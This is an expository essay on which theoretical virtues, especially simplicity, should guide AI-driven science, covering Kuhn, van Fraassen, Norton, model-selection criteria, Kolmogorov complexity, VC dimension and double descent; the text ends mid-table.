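# Which epistemic virtues should govern machine-driven science, and can they differ from human standards?

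## What are theoretical virtues, and which of them point to truth?

Scientists judge theories by their agreement with observation, but they also favour theories that are simple, cover a wide range of phenomena, fit well with established knowledge or open up new research. Philosophers of science call such features theoretical virtues, meaning features that count in favour of accepting a theory or working with it. *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* (Mohammadian, 2025) finds almost all of the usual virtues in Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century notes on what makes a good hypothesis.

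Until recently, only humans used the list. AI systems now propose hypotheses, test them and write up the results, and whether they should follow the same standards is an open question. Much depends on why the virtues matter. If simple theories are more likely to be true than complicated ones, any inquirer who wants the truth has a reason to prefer them. But a machine might reasonably do without that preference if people have it because their working memories are small and they tire of long calculations. Philosophers were debating which virtues point to truth and which suit human limits long before such machines existed.

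### Why evidence leaves a choice

Suppose a scientist measures some quantity at three times and gets 0 at time 0, 1 at time 1 and 2 at time 2. The obvious theory is the straight line y = x. But consider this formula, where c can be any number at all:

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

At each of the three times, one of the factors is zero, so the added term vanishes and the curve runs exactly through the data. Every value of c gives such a curve, so there are infinitely many, and they differ at all other times. For time 3, the straight line predicts 3, the curve with c = 1 predicts 9, and the curve with c = −0.5 predicts 0.

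A fourth measurement still leaves infinitely many curves that fit the data. If the value at time 3 is 3, only the straight line in the original family still fits. But multiplying the extra term by (x − 3) gives a new family that passes through all four points. At time 4 its members predict 4 + 24c, which again could be any number. The same method works for any finite number of measurements. Real measurements also contain error, which allows even more curves, because a curve then only has to pass near the points.

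Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, states that no amount of data can uniquely determine the choice of a theory, because a theory's content goes beyond what observation can check.

Nobody would seriously propose the curve with c = 1, but scientists have had to choose between real theories that fit the same data. In the sixteenth century, astronomers had Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the sun at the centre. Both predicted the positions of the planets well. Copernicus did slightly better because he had newer observations, but Norton points out in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have caught up by adjusting the older system. Then, in 1609 and 1610, Galileo's telescope showed Venus passing through phases that Ptolemy's arrangement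 made impossible. Like the fourth measurement, this observation eliminated one theory, but more than one remained. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth, also allowed for the phases. Keas (2017) argues in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* that if fit with the evidence had been the only criterion, astronomers of the time would have had insufficient reason to accept that the earth moves.

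### Kuhn's five criteria and a longer list

The best-known account of what else scientists go by comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Critics of his earlier work had accused him of reducing the choice between theories to mob psychology. He replied in an essay of 1977, "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", which named five criteria that scientists share:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing observations and experiments.
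- Consistency: the theory does not contradict itself or other accepted theories.
- Scope: it covers more than the observations that it was built to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to relationships that nobody had noticed.

Kuhn's more controversial claim was that competent scientists who accept all five criteria can still choose differently. One reason is that the criteria are vague. Copernicus's system was hardly simpler than Ptolemy's if simplicity means less work in calculating where a planet will be, but it was simpler if that means needing less machinery to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. The criteria can also conflict. Copernicus tied together motions that Ptolemy had treated separately, but the physics of the day could make no sense of a moving earth, so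 scope and simplicity favoured Copernicus's system while consistency with other theories favoured Ptolemy's. Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a decision rather than rules that settle it. The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that the difficulty goes deeper than vagueness. By Mohammadian's account of the argument, no unique algorithm can turn the rankings of theories on each separate virtue into a choice of theory.

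Kuhn still did not think the criteria were optional. In words from his last years that Keas quotes, he held that scientists who abandoned them "would be abandoning science". Together, the two claims complicate any comparison between people and machines, because scientists share the criteria but weight them in a range of respectable ways. A machine that disagrees with one physicist about how much an extra assumption should count against a theory may agree with another. To differ from human standards, its weighting would have to fall outside that range.

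Kuhn did not sort his criteria. Keas does, and counts at least twelve major virtues in four classes.

| Class | Virtues | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Accuracy, causal adequacy, explanatory depth | How well the theory accounts for events and regularities in the world |
| Coherential | Internal consistency, internal coherence, universal coherence | How well its parts fit with each other and with other knowledge |
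| Aesthetic | Beauty, simplicity, unification | How much it explains for the amount of theory it uses |
| Diachronic | Durability, fruitfulness, applicability | How it performs after its first proposal |

A theory has causal adequacy if it names causes that could plausibly produce the effects. The theory that continents move lacked it for decades, but geologists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s because of new evidence from the sea floor, before they had settled on a mechanism. So scientists sometimes accept a theory that is accurate but not yet causally adequate. Internal coherence rules out contradictions and also ad hoc hypotheses, which are additions tacked on to solve one isolated problem. A simple theory explains the same facts as its rivals with less theoretical content, and a unified theory explains more kinds of facts with the same content. The diachronic virtues take time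 to develop, so no theory can have them when it is first proposed.

Keas orders the first three classes by decreasing weight, as most philosophers judge it, and allows that the aesthetic virtues might carry none. His definitions also suggest that some virtues could depend on the inquirer. He defines beauty by the pleasure a theory gives to well-informed, properly functioning persons, and internal coherence by whether a theory's parts make an intuitively plausible whole. Judgments of both could therefore vary depending on whose pleasure or intuition counts, while his definitions of accuracy and internal consistency don't mention pleasure or intuition.

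All twelve are virtues of theories, not of a person's character. Open-mindedness and intellectual honesty are qualities of scientists, and a scientist who has both can still produce a theory that is inaccurate and full of ad hoc repairs. The broader term "epistemic virtue" covers any quality that serves the pursuit of truth or understanding, whether it belongs to a theory or to a community of inquirers. A community's practice of checking its members' results is one example.

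### Artificial scientists

An artificial scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, such as proposing hypotheses, testing them and reporting the results, with little human help. In a machine-driven scientific community, AI systems do most of the work of proposing hypotheses, testing them, reviewing research and building on earlier results.

Current systems come fairly close to the first definition. In 2026, *Nature* published descriptions of three of them, all built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, covers the most stages. It generates an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it, which is possible because its experiments run entirely on a computer. Google's Co-Scientist mainly develops biomedical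 hypotheses. Several AI agents propose, criticise and rank them, and human scientists then test them in the laboratory. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposes candidate treatments and experiments to test them, and it analyses the data, but people carry out the experiments. In one project it suggested ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. None of the three amounts to a machine-driven community, because people still choose the broad problems and decide which results to believe and build on.

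The philosophical literature has mostly left out such systems. Mohammadian limits his account to theorizing by human beings and sets aside the black-box models that machine learning produces. He says these methods are not suited to human cognitive capacities, and that the virtues relevant to human theorizing may not apply to them. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but it leaves open which virtues would stop applying, and why.

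### Signs of truth or conveniences?

Keas uses "evidential" for one class of virtues. The word also has a second sense, which cuts across his classes and matters more for machines. In this sense, a theoretical virtue is evidential if its presence is a reason to think the theory true or reliable. A virtue is pragmatic if it makes a theory easier or more useful for particular users without making it more likely to be true. Hardly anyone doubts that accuracy is evidential, but there is disagreement about the other virtues.

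Bas van Fraassen gave the most restrictive answer in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his view science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true, including things that nobody has yet looked at. A scientist who accepts a theory need believe only that much. Someone can work with quarks every day and stay agnostic about whether there are any. On this view only empirical adequacy and consistency bear on belief, and virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power are pragmatic. Van Fraassen never denied that scientists care about them. Mizrahi, in *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, quotes him listing the many things for which scientists praise theories, from mathematical elegance to, "most of all", being explanatory. His point was that the praise gives no further reason to think a theory true. (Because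 "observable" here means observable by human beings, the position led to a dispute with Paul Churchland about creatures with other senses.)

One of van Fraassen's arguments uses elementary probability to show that a theory can't be more likely to be true than to be empirically adequate. Every true theory is empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory may be false in what it implies about things that nobody can observe. An explanation that goes beyond the observable adds claims to a theory, and adding claims can't make a theory more probable. The explanation therefore makes the theory more informative but, if anything, less likely to be true. This argument is valid, but it compares a theory with a weaker part of itself, while scientists usually compare rivals, neither of which contains the other. Between such rivals, the theory that explains more can also be the more probable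 one.

His other argument appeals to what scientists do. They tend to refuse additions to a theory that explain more without implying anything new that anyone could observe, whereas they would have reason to welcome them if explanatory power were valuable in itself. Van Fraassen dismissed such additions as "philosophical playthings". Mohammadian remarks that one could call refusing them misguided, but that van Fraassen would treat the disagreement as an acceptable difference in stance, which makes it hard to argue him out of his position.

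Ernan McMullin held that some of the contested virtues do indicate truth. He agreed that a theory must first account for the data already in hand, and he gave little weight to simplicity. He was impressed by a theory's record over time, above all its novel predictions, which concern matters outside the data that the theory was made to fit. McMullin reasoned that the success of such a prediction would be unexpected if the structure that the theory postulates were a fiction. The standard example, which Keas describes, is the discovery of Neptune, a planet that was unknown when Newton devised his theory. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's physics gave for it. In 1845 and 1846 two astronomers independently used that physics to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and observers found Neptune within one degree of the position that one of them, Le Verrier,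 had calculated.

Van Fraassen replied to arguments of this kind that scientists drop theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones still in use are successful, just as it is no surprise that surviving species cope with their surroundings. This explains why current theories fit the tests they have passed, but it doesn't explain very well why one of them should succeed somewhere new, which is what McMullin cared about. But the method that worked for Neptune failed with Mercury. Astronomers looked for half a century for a physical source of a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit and found none, and Einstein resolved the matter by replacing Newton's theory. The novel success with Neptune was therefore at most a sign that Newton had got something approximately right.

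Samuel Schindler extended the realist case in *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018). He thinks philosophers have focused too narrowly on novel prediction, without much justification, and that other virtues, such as simplicity and coherence, also affect what we are entitled to believe about the world.

Keas adopts a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Steel that allows a position between the two camps. A virtue has intrinsic epistemic value if having it either amounts to getting something true or is required for truth. It has extrinsic epistemic value if it helps inquirers reach the truth without itself being a sign of it. For example, trying the simplest hypothesis first could be a good way to find the truth even if the truth is usually complicated. So a virtue that doesn't indicate truth may still matter to a truth-seeker.

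### Douglas's four cells

Part of the disagreement comes from treating each virtue as a single thing. Douglas (2013), in *The Value of Cognitive Values*, draws two distinctions among the virtues. The first is between minimal criteria, which a theory must meet to be acceptable, and ideal desiderata, which are good to have. The second is between virtues of the theory taken alone and virtues of its relation to the evidence. Together, these distinctions give four categories, shown here with an example of each.

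| | The theory taken alone | The theory in relation to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | Internal consistency | Accuracy about the evidence already in hand |
| Ideal desideratum | A simple formula, which is easy to work with | A novel prediction that comes true, or one simple account that fits very different kinds of evidence |

A theory that fails either minimal criterion is flawed, whatever its other strengths. In the bottom row, Douglas treats the ideal features of a theory taken alone as pragmatic considerations, and finds what she calls genuine epistemic assurance only in the relation between theory and evidence.

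The curves from earlier show why this makes sense. The formula y = 2x is exactly as simple as y = x, but it misses two of the three data points, so its simplicity did nothing to make it true. Now suppose that y = x fits a hundred scattered measurements. That is also a kind of simplicity, but it is a relation between the formula and the data, and it is much harder to achieve through luck or contrivance. A curve with a hundred adjustable numbers could fit any hundred points, so its success would tell us very little. Statisticians have formal versions of this idea. "Simple" therefore refers to a convenience in one cell and something like evidence in another, and van Fraassen and his opponents can each be right about one of them. Van Fraassen could still reply that the assurance in the last cell extends only to observable matters.

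The division shows where to look for differences between artificial and human scientists. A machine that ignored the virtues in the lower left cell would lose some convenience, possibly one it never needed. But if it ignored those in the lower right cell, it would lose a check against theories contrived to fit their data, which it needs as much as any human does.

### Norton's objection

Norton agrees that scientists use simplicity and explanatory power to assess evidence, but he denies that these virtues have any evidential force of their own. His "material theory of induction" holds that there are no universal rules for reasoning from evidence to theory. Facts about the particular domain justify each inference, and words like "simple" or "harmonious" are convenient stand-ins for those facts.

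He uses a puzzle about confirmation to explain what the stand-ins do. Let A be a claim from astronomy and B an unrelated claim from economics. The hypothesis "A and B" implies A. If evidence supports any hypothesis that implies it, then observing A supports "A and B", and so seems to support B as well, which is absurd. Support can pass from one part of a hypothesis to another only if something connects the parts. When scientists call a theory unified or harmonious, they are referring to such a connection.

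Norton's main example is Copernicus's system, which its admirers, starting with Copernicus himself, praised for its harmony and symmetry. Norton explains what lay behind the praise. We watch the planets from an earth that circles the sun once a year, so they all seem to wobble in step with its motion. The apparent motion of one planet is enough to determine the earth's motion, and if the theory is true, that same motion must also show up in the apparent paths of all the others. In Ptolemy's system this coordination was a coincidence. Anyone who understood this could give a reason to favour Copernicus without mentioning harmony.

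Norton also objects to the words "virtue" and "value", and he blames Kuhn for their popularity. People prize values as ends in themselves, whereas a criterion for choosing theories is a means of getting closer to the truth. A community can also choose its values, within limits, but it can't choose which criteria work. No society could make reading entrails a good guide to the future by deciding to value it. Kuhn admitted that he couldn't explain why a science run on his criteria produces such powerful techniques of prediction and control, and he said that explaining it would mean solving the problem of induction (the old problem of what justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones). Norton calls this a false dilemma, because showing that a criterion leads towards the truth does not always require solving that problem. Consistency, for example, is easy to justify because a theory that contradicts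 itself must make at least one false claim.

Norton's complaint about Kuhn seems fair, but Norton's own account has a gap. It relies on background facts that someone has to know, presumably by reasoning from earlier evidence, and that reasoning would need background facts too. Still, the account raises the possibility that a virtue is a good guide in one field and a bad one in another, and the debate between van Fraassen and McMullin tends to hide this possibility. If so, an artificial scientist that learned from physics to prefer simple laws could go wrong by applying that preference to ecology, and a human physicist who moved into ecology could make the same mistake.

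### How often scientists mention the virtues

Philosophers mostly argue from a few famous episodes, relying heavily on Copernicus. Mizrahi tested whether ordinary scientific writing supports their arguments. In December 2019 he searched the journal archive JSTOR for words that express seven virtues (Kuhn's five, plus testability and the absence of ad hoc assumptions) within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model". He covered nine fields, from physics and astronomy to botany and sociology. The largest, biological sciences, had about 1.3 million publications. For each field he then calculated, for example, what share of the publications containing "theory" also had a word for simplicity nearby.

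No virtue appeared in as many as 20 per cent of the publications that talk about theories, 15 per cent of those that talk about hypotheses or 30 per cent of those that talk about models. Simplicity was the most common virtue in physics throughout, at 19 per cent near "theory" and 26 per cent near "model". In the life sciences, no virtue appeared near "theory" in much more than 3 per cent of publications, but consistency appeared near "hypothesis" in 8 or 9 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in psychology. Accuracy appeared most often near "model", for instance in 23 per cent of astronomy publications. Fruitfulness, which philosophers rate highly, hardly appeared.

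Mizrahi rightly doesn't take this as a refutation of the philosophers. A search finds only what scientists write down, and they may be guided by preferences they never mention. The counts are also rough, and could be too high or too low. His search words for simplicity include "simply", which can appear near "theory" for reasons unrelated to simplicity, and "fit" near "model" often refers to routine statistics. Many of the matches for consistency probably come from sentences reporting that results are consistent with a hypothesis. Those sentences describe agreement with evidence, which Kuhn would have counted as accuracy. The chemistry sample had only 761 publications.

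The study does support Kuhn's observation that people apply the criteria unevenly, since the emphasis varies with the field and the kind of thing being assessed. It also suggests that a language model may not learn the standards of science from published papers. If scientists rarely state why they prefer one theory to another, the papers contain many examples of their choices but few of their reasons.

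### Changing the inquirer

The dispute suggests testing any proposed virtue by imagining a different inquirer in the same world with the same evidence. This inquirer might have a perfect memory, think a million times faster, or have different senses or goals. If the reason for the virtue no longer applies, the virtue is pragmatic.

Copernicus's book appeared in 1543 with a preface by Andreas Osiander, who urged readers not to look for truth in astronomical hypotheses. He had a good argument. Astronomers knew that two different constructions, an off-centre circle and a small circle riding on a larger one, could produce exactly the same motion in the sky, so no observation of the motion could distinguish them. Osiander wrote that the astronomer will then prefer the hypothesis that is "easiest to grasp". An astronomer with a computer's speed and memory would lose that reason, because both constructions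 would be equally easy. Ease of grasp was therefore a pragmatic virtue. Internal consistency does not depend on the reader's speed or memory, because a theory that contradicts itself contains a falsehood whoever reads it.

The test needs some care when we vary an inquirer's goals or senses. An inquirer with no interest in truth would have no use for accuracy, but that doesn't make accuracy pragmatic. A virtue is pragmatic only if the change removes the reason to think the theory true or reliable, whether or not the inquirer cares about truth. New senses would normally bring new evidence, which the test doesn't allow, so we keep the record of observations the same. We then ask whether two inquirers should draw different conclusions from that record if one finds part of it vivid and the other finds that part abstract.

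The reason for a virtue that survives the test may still depend on the domain, as Norton would expect. The test can't detect this because it varies the inquirer but holds the world fixed. A virtue that fails the test can still be useful to machines. Real computers have limited memory, time and energy, so a theory that needs less of these has a practical advantage, though the theories that are easy for a computer to run may be very different from those that are easy for a person to use.

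Finally, the test applies to the reasons for a virtue, and a virtue can have several, which makes simplicity the hardest case. Some people have defended it because simple theories are easier to remember and calculate with, a reason that fails the test. Another defence is that theories with fewer adjustable numbers tend to predict new data better, and that argument doesn't depend on who makes the predictions.

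## What does simplicity mean for an artificial scientist?

The preference for simple theories is usually called Occam's razor, after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar. The familiar wording, that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity, doesn't appear in his surviving works and comes from John Punch, an Irish Franciscan who published it in 1639. A human scientist can judge simplicity by feel, but a program that ranks thousands of hypotheses needs a numerical measure of it. Several measures are available, and they can rank the same two theories in opposite orders.

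### Entities, parameters and symbols

Punch's wording suggests counting the kinds of things a theory says exist. When astronomers explained the path of Uranus by an unseen planet, they added an object but no new kind. A new force that acted only on Uranus would have added a new kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the count slippery. It is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a living cell adds as much to the total as an electron.

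Statisticians instead count a theory's adjustable parameters, the numbers that scientists set by fitting the theory to data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, and a cubic curve has four.

Computer scientists tend to measure a theory's simplicity by the length of its description, in symbols or bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the length of an explanation as stated, given the background theory, from the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

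These measures can rank theories differently. A chemistry with about a hundred kinds of atom posits far more kinds of entity than one that builds every atom from protons, neutrons and electrons. But deriving the behaviour of a hundred elements from three particles takes quantum mechanics, so the theory with fewer kinds of entity may take longer to write down.

### Overfitting and the price of a parameter

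Suppose that a quantity follows y = x, where x is time, and that a slightly faulty instrument reads 0.1, 0.9 and 2.1 at times 0, 1 and 2. The parabola y = 0.1 + 0.6x + 0.2x² passes through all three readings. The best straight line, y = 0.03 + x, misses them by 0.07 to 0.13. At time 5 the true value is 5, while the line gives 5.03 and the parabola gives 8.1.

The parabola did worse because its extra parameter let it fit the instrument's errors, which won't follow the same pattern in new measurements. Statisticians call this overfitting. It happens whether a person or a computer chooses the parabola, since both would predict 8.1.

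One remedy is to add a penalty for each parameter. The two best-known formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of data points. L is the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data once its parameters have their best-fitting values. A better fit raises L and so lowers both scores, and the model with the lowest score wins. Take two models of the same 100 measurements:

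| | Parameters (k) | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | −120 | 246 | 253.8 |
| Model B | 10 | −112 | 244 | 270.1 |

Model B has seven more parameters than model A, and its better fit lowers either score by 16 points. Under AIC, the extra parameters add 14 points, so AIC favors B by 2. Under BIC, each parameter adds ln 100, or about 4.6 points, so the seven add about 32 and BIC favors A by about 16.

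The penalties differ because the formulas serve different goals. AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates how probable each model is given the data, assuming all the models start out equally probable. When one of the candidates is true, BIC becomes almost certain to select it as data accumulate, while AIC still has some chance of selecting a larger model than necessary. So someone who wants forecasts and someone who wants to know which causes are at work can reasonably choose different models based on the same hundred measurements. If an artificial scientist chose B and a human colleague chose A, they might differ only in what they wanted the model for.

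The disagreement may also disappear with more data. If B's advantage in fit is real, it should grow roughly in proportion to the number of measurements, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 300 measurements, B's better fit would improve its BIC by about 48 points and its extra parameters would worsen it by about 40, so B would score better on BIC too.

### Short in which language?

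The minimum description length principle treats a hypothesis as a way of compressing data. It selects the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and to state the data using it.

For example, 1,000 coin tosses take 1,000 bits to write down one by one. If 900 of them came up heads, a code designed for that bias needs only about 469 bits. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 more, so the hypothesis of a biased coin shortens the description by about 521 bits. With 500 heads, the code saves nothing, and stating the number of heads makes the description about 10 bits longer.

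The data don't determine the bias exactly, so a rounded value is enough. The standard calculation gives about half of log₂ n bits per parameter, which is BIC's penalty in different units and comes to 5 bits here.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π look patternless, but a short program can generate them, so their complexity is low. A million digits from a fair lottery machine will almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits. No algorithm can calculate this shortest length for every string, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file.

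The length also depends on the programming language. A result called the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The theorem holds because someone can write an interpreter for V in the language U. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in V turns it into a program in U, so c only has to cover the interpreter's length. The constant is the same for all strings, so it hardly matters for very long ones. But scientific laws are short. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, we can't use the theorem to decide which of two laws is simpler when one takes 300 bits and the other 400. Sterkenburg (2023) adds in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex.

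A person and a machine could each correctly call their own theory the shorter one, because a theory's length depends on the language used to write it. Human mathematics has short names for sines and derivatives because people have found them useful for centuries. Ordinary language can describe a chair with a wobbly leg in a few words, but a program that had to recognize one from the pixels of a photograph would be very long. A machine trained on gene activity might have an equally compact internal code for a pattern across ten thousand genes that a biologist would need pages to describe.

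### Adding the cost of computing time

Kolmogorov's measure ignores how long the shortest program takes to run, which could be longer than the age of the universe. Leonid Levin proposed a version that adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time), over all programs that print x

Under Levin's measure, each doubling of the running time adds as much to a program's score as one extra bit of length. Suppose that program X is 20 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, while program Y is 30 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps. X is simpler by Kolmogorov's measure, which counts only length. By Levin's, X scores 60 (20 + 40) and Y scores 50 (30 + 20), so Y is simpler.

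The score also indicates how hard a program is to find. Levin described a search that runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. The search finishes running a program after roughly 2ˢ steps, where s is the program's score. For Y that is 2⁵⁰ steps, or 13 days on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. X would take the same computer about 36 years, but a computer a thousand times faster would reach it in 13 days. Real artificial scientists search far more cleverly, but the example shows that two inquirers with the same data and the same measure of simplicity can reach different theories because one has more computing power.

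### Sterkenburg's argument for keeping the options few

None of this explains why a learner that doesn't assume the world is simple should prefer simplicity. In a 2025 journal article, Sterkenburg gives a reason that draws on statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of when success on training data carries over to new data.

He considers problems in which a learner sorts things into two groups, such as underwater photographs with and without a seabass. If the program records the size of the main object and the brightness of each picture, every photograph becomes a point on a square. A hypothesis is a rule that divides the square, for example with a straight line. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, such as all straight lines, and selects the one that makes the fewest errors on the training photographs.

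Sterkenburg measures the simplicity of the whole class of hypotheses, rather than of any single one, by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. There are eight ways to assign two labels to three points, and if the points don't lie on one line, a straight line can produce each of the eight. Straight lines can't do this for any set of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Straight lines therefore have a VC dimension of 3, and more flexible curves have a higher one.

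The central theorem of the field connects this number to reliability. If a class has VC dimension d and the learner has m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in the class satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

If d is infinite, no amount of data gives such a guarantee. The theorem assumes nothing about the pattern in the data, but it requires training examples and new cases to come independently from the same source.

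A learner must keep its class of hypotheses simple if its training error is to be a good guide to its future error. It should aim for such a guide, so it should keep the class simple. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument because it recommends simplicity as a means to that end.

The conclusion is narrower than the usual understanding of Occam's razor because it does not favour short formulas. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that what matters is how many hypotheses the learner considers, so a small class of long formulas has the same guarantee as an equally small class of short ones. The class of curves y = sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension even though it has only one parameter. This means that any number of points can be placed so that, whichever of them one chooses, some value of α makes the curve positive at exactly those points.

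A learner should also follow the advice only up to a point. A learner with a single hypothesis in its class gets the best possible guarantee but can't learn anything. The guarantee is only that the learner will probably find something close to the best hypothesis in its class, and the best may still be poor. So the learner has to use what it already knows about the subject to decide which hypotheses it can safely leave out.

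Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, considers learners that can't commit to one small hypothesis class. Such a learner can order many classes from simple to complex and choose the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the complexity of its class. AIC and BIC have the same structure. Sterkenburg defends this method by arguing that the learner can gain a lot and lose little. In his example, a hundred nested classes have VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Compared with a method that treats all the classes alike, the penalised method has an error term about half as large if the best hypothesis lies in class 25, and two or three per cent larger if it lies only in class 100.

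This is also Sterkenburg's answer to Norton, who thinks that simplicity merely stands in for facts about the domain. In curve fitting, as Sterkenburg describes Norton's view, these facts include how the errors arise, which functions suit the subject, and which families of curves should come first. Sterkenburg agrees that a well-chosen order gives better results. But the penalty is still a sensible bet for a learner that isn't sure it has chosen well, so it doesn't just express a belief that the world is simple.

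The learner has to fix the classes before it sees the data, a condition that matters a great deal for artificial scientists. The mathematics does not prevent anyone from later defining a class that contains a single curve through every point, giving it a short name and calling it simple. A system that can invent concepts and test thousands of analyses in an afternoon has many more opportunities to do this than a person, whether or not it intends to.

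### Manski's objection

The economist Charles Manski rejects appeals to Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) complain that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, and they conjecture that superintelligent machines might too. However one defines the word, they know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They observe that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, with a few kinds of particle making up galaxies and organic molecules making up mammals.

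Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who holds that simplicity is evidence for truth and that we can know this without experience. Manski also asks why a scientist has to select one hypothesis rather than report what follows from every plausible hypothesis that fits the data.

Surveys illustrate his point. Dominitz and Manski report that 67.1 per cent of households responded to the main US labour survey in July 2025. If 60 per cent of respondents to such a survey answer yes to a question, the simplest hypothesis is that non-respondents would have answered in the same proportions, which gives 60 per cent overall. But the true figure could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if all the non-respondents would have said no, to 73 per cent, if all would have said yes. A larger survey with the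 same response rate wouldn't narrow this range.

Manski and Sterkenburg don't conflict on the central point. Sterkenburg never claims that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and both of Manski's papers quote him saying that his argument doesn't rely on that. They also address different problems. Sterkenburg's guarantee covers errors that come from small samples, and these errors shrink as the sample grows. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, but nobody can assume this about people who didn't respond.

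Manski and Sterkenburg disagree about how much simplicity matters. Manski grants that it is relevant when comparing how much computation algorithms need, but finds its wider relevance to science obscure. That seems too dismissive, because protection against overfitting would make predictions more accurate even if computation were unlimited. But as Sterkenburg notes, philosophers mostly agree that lessons from statistical formulas don't extend to choices like the one between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Sterkenburg's argument therefore covers less of science than Occam's razor is usually thought to cover.

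Manski's question about choosing a single hypothesis has more force for machines than for people. A person can keep only a few rival theories in mind, and a textbook has room for about as many. A machine could keep track of ten thousand weighted hypotheses and report the spread of their predictions. It would have less need to settle on one theory, though it would still have to limit the ten thousand to avoid overfitting.

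### Why very large networks don't overfit as expected

Modern neural networks seem to break these rules. Many have more parameters than training examples and can fit the training data perfectly, errors included, but still predict new cases well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Sterkenburg acknowledges that it challenges the advice both to keep the class simple and to trade fit for simplicity.

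Researchers began to resolve this around 2019 with a finding called double descent, whose history *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarizes. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. Later experiments produced the same pattern in modern networks by varying model size, the amount of data and training time.

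The number of available solutions helps explain the peak. A model with just enough parameters to fit the data can do so in essentially one way, and the resulting curve may swing wildly between the points. A larger model can fit the data in infinitely many ways, and the outcome depends on which one the training procedure selects.

The earlier curves, y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2), all fit the same three points. A cubic has four parameters, one more than there are points. A learner that selects, from the perfect fits, the one with the smallest coefficients on x² and x³ will choose c = 0, the straight line. If a fourth measurement then gives 9 at time 3, the same learner will switch to c = 1. A learner restricted to straight lines could not fit all four points.

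*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that a large network can represent extremely complicated functions but has a soft preference for simple ones that fit the data. On this view, the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex the network's eventual solution will be. The paper reproduces benign overfitting and double descent in simple linear models, and argues that theoretical frameworks several decades old can account for both.

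Usually nobody writes this preference for simplicity into the network explicitly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) traces it to design choices such as architecture, width and depth, and to the way training searches for a solution. Some of it may exist before training starts. Researchers have proved that, for certain wide networks with yes-or-no inputs, random parameter settings tend to produce simple functions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* tests whether any trace of that initial tendency remains after training.

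This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the justification for simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the classical theory proves a connection between reliable prediction and simple classes of models, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual models. The problem of language then returns, because someone has to define what makes one function simpler than another, and several of the studies use stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity. A network's preference also helps only where it suits the problem. Learning theorists have proved that no learner does well on every possible problem, so the success of these networks presumably depends partly on the kinds of data people give them.

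### Simplicity as a setting

The preference for simplicity is hidden in a neural network but explicit in symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Many such programs start with a population of random formulas, alter and recombine them, and keep the best. They also save the most accurate formula found at each length. These formulas form a curve that shows how much accuracy each extra symbol adds.

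The period of a pendulum is a good illustration because the exact answer is known. For small swings, the period hardly depends on the size of the swing, but large swings take longer. The table shows four formulas for the period as a multiple of its small-swing value, where θ is the largest angle of the swing in radians. Each number, variable and operation counts as one symbol.

| Formula | Symbols | Largest error for swings up to 90° |
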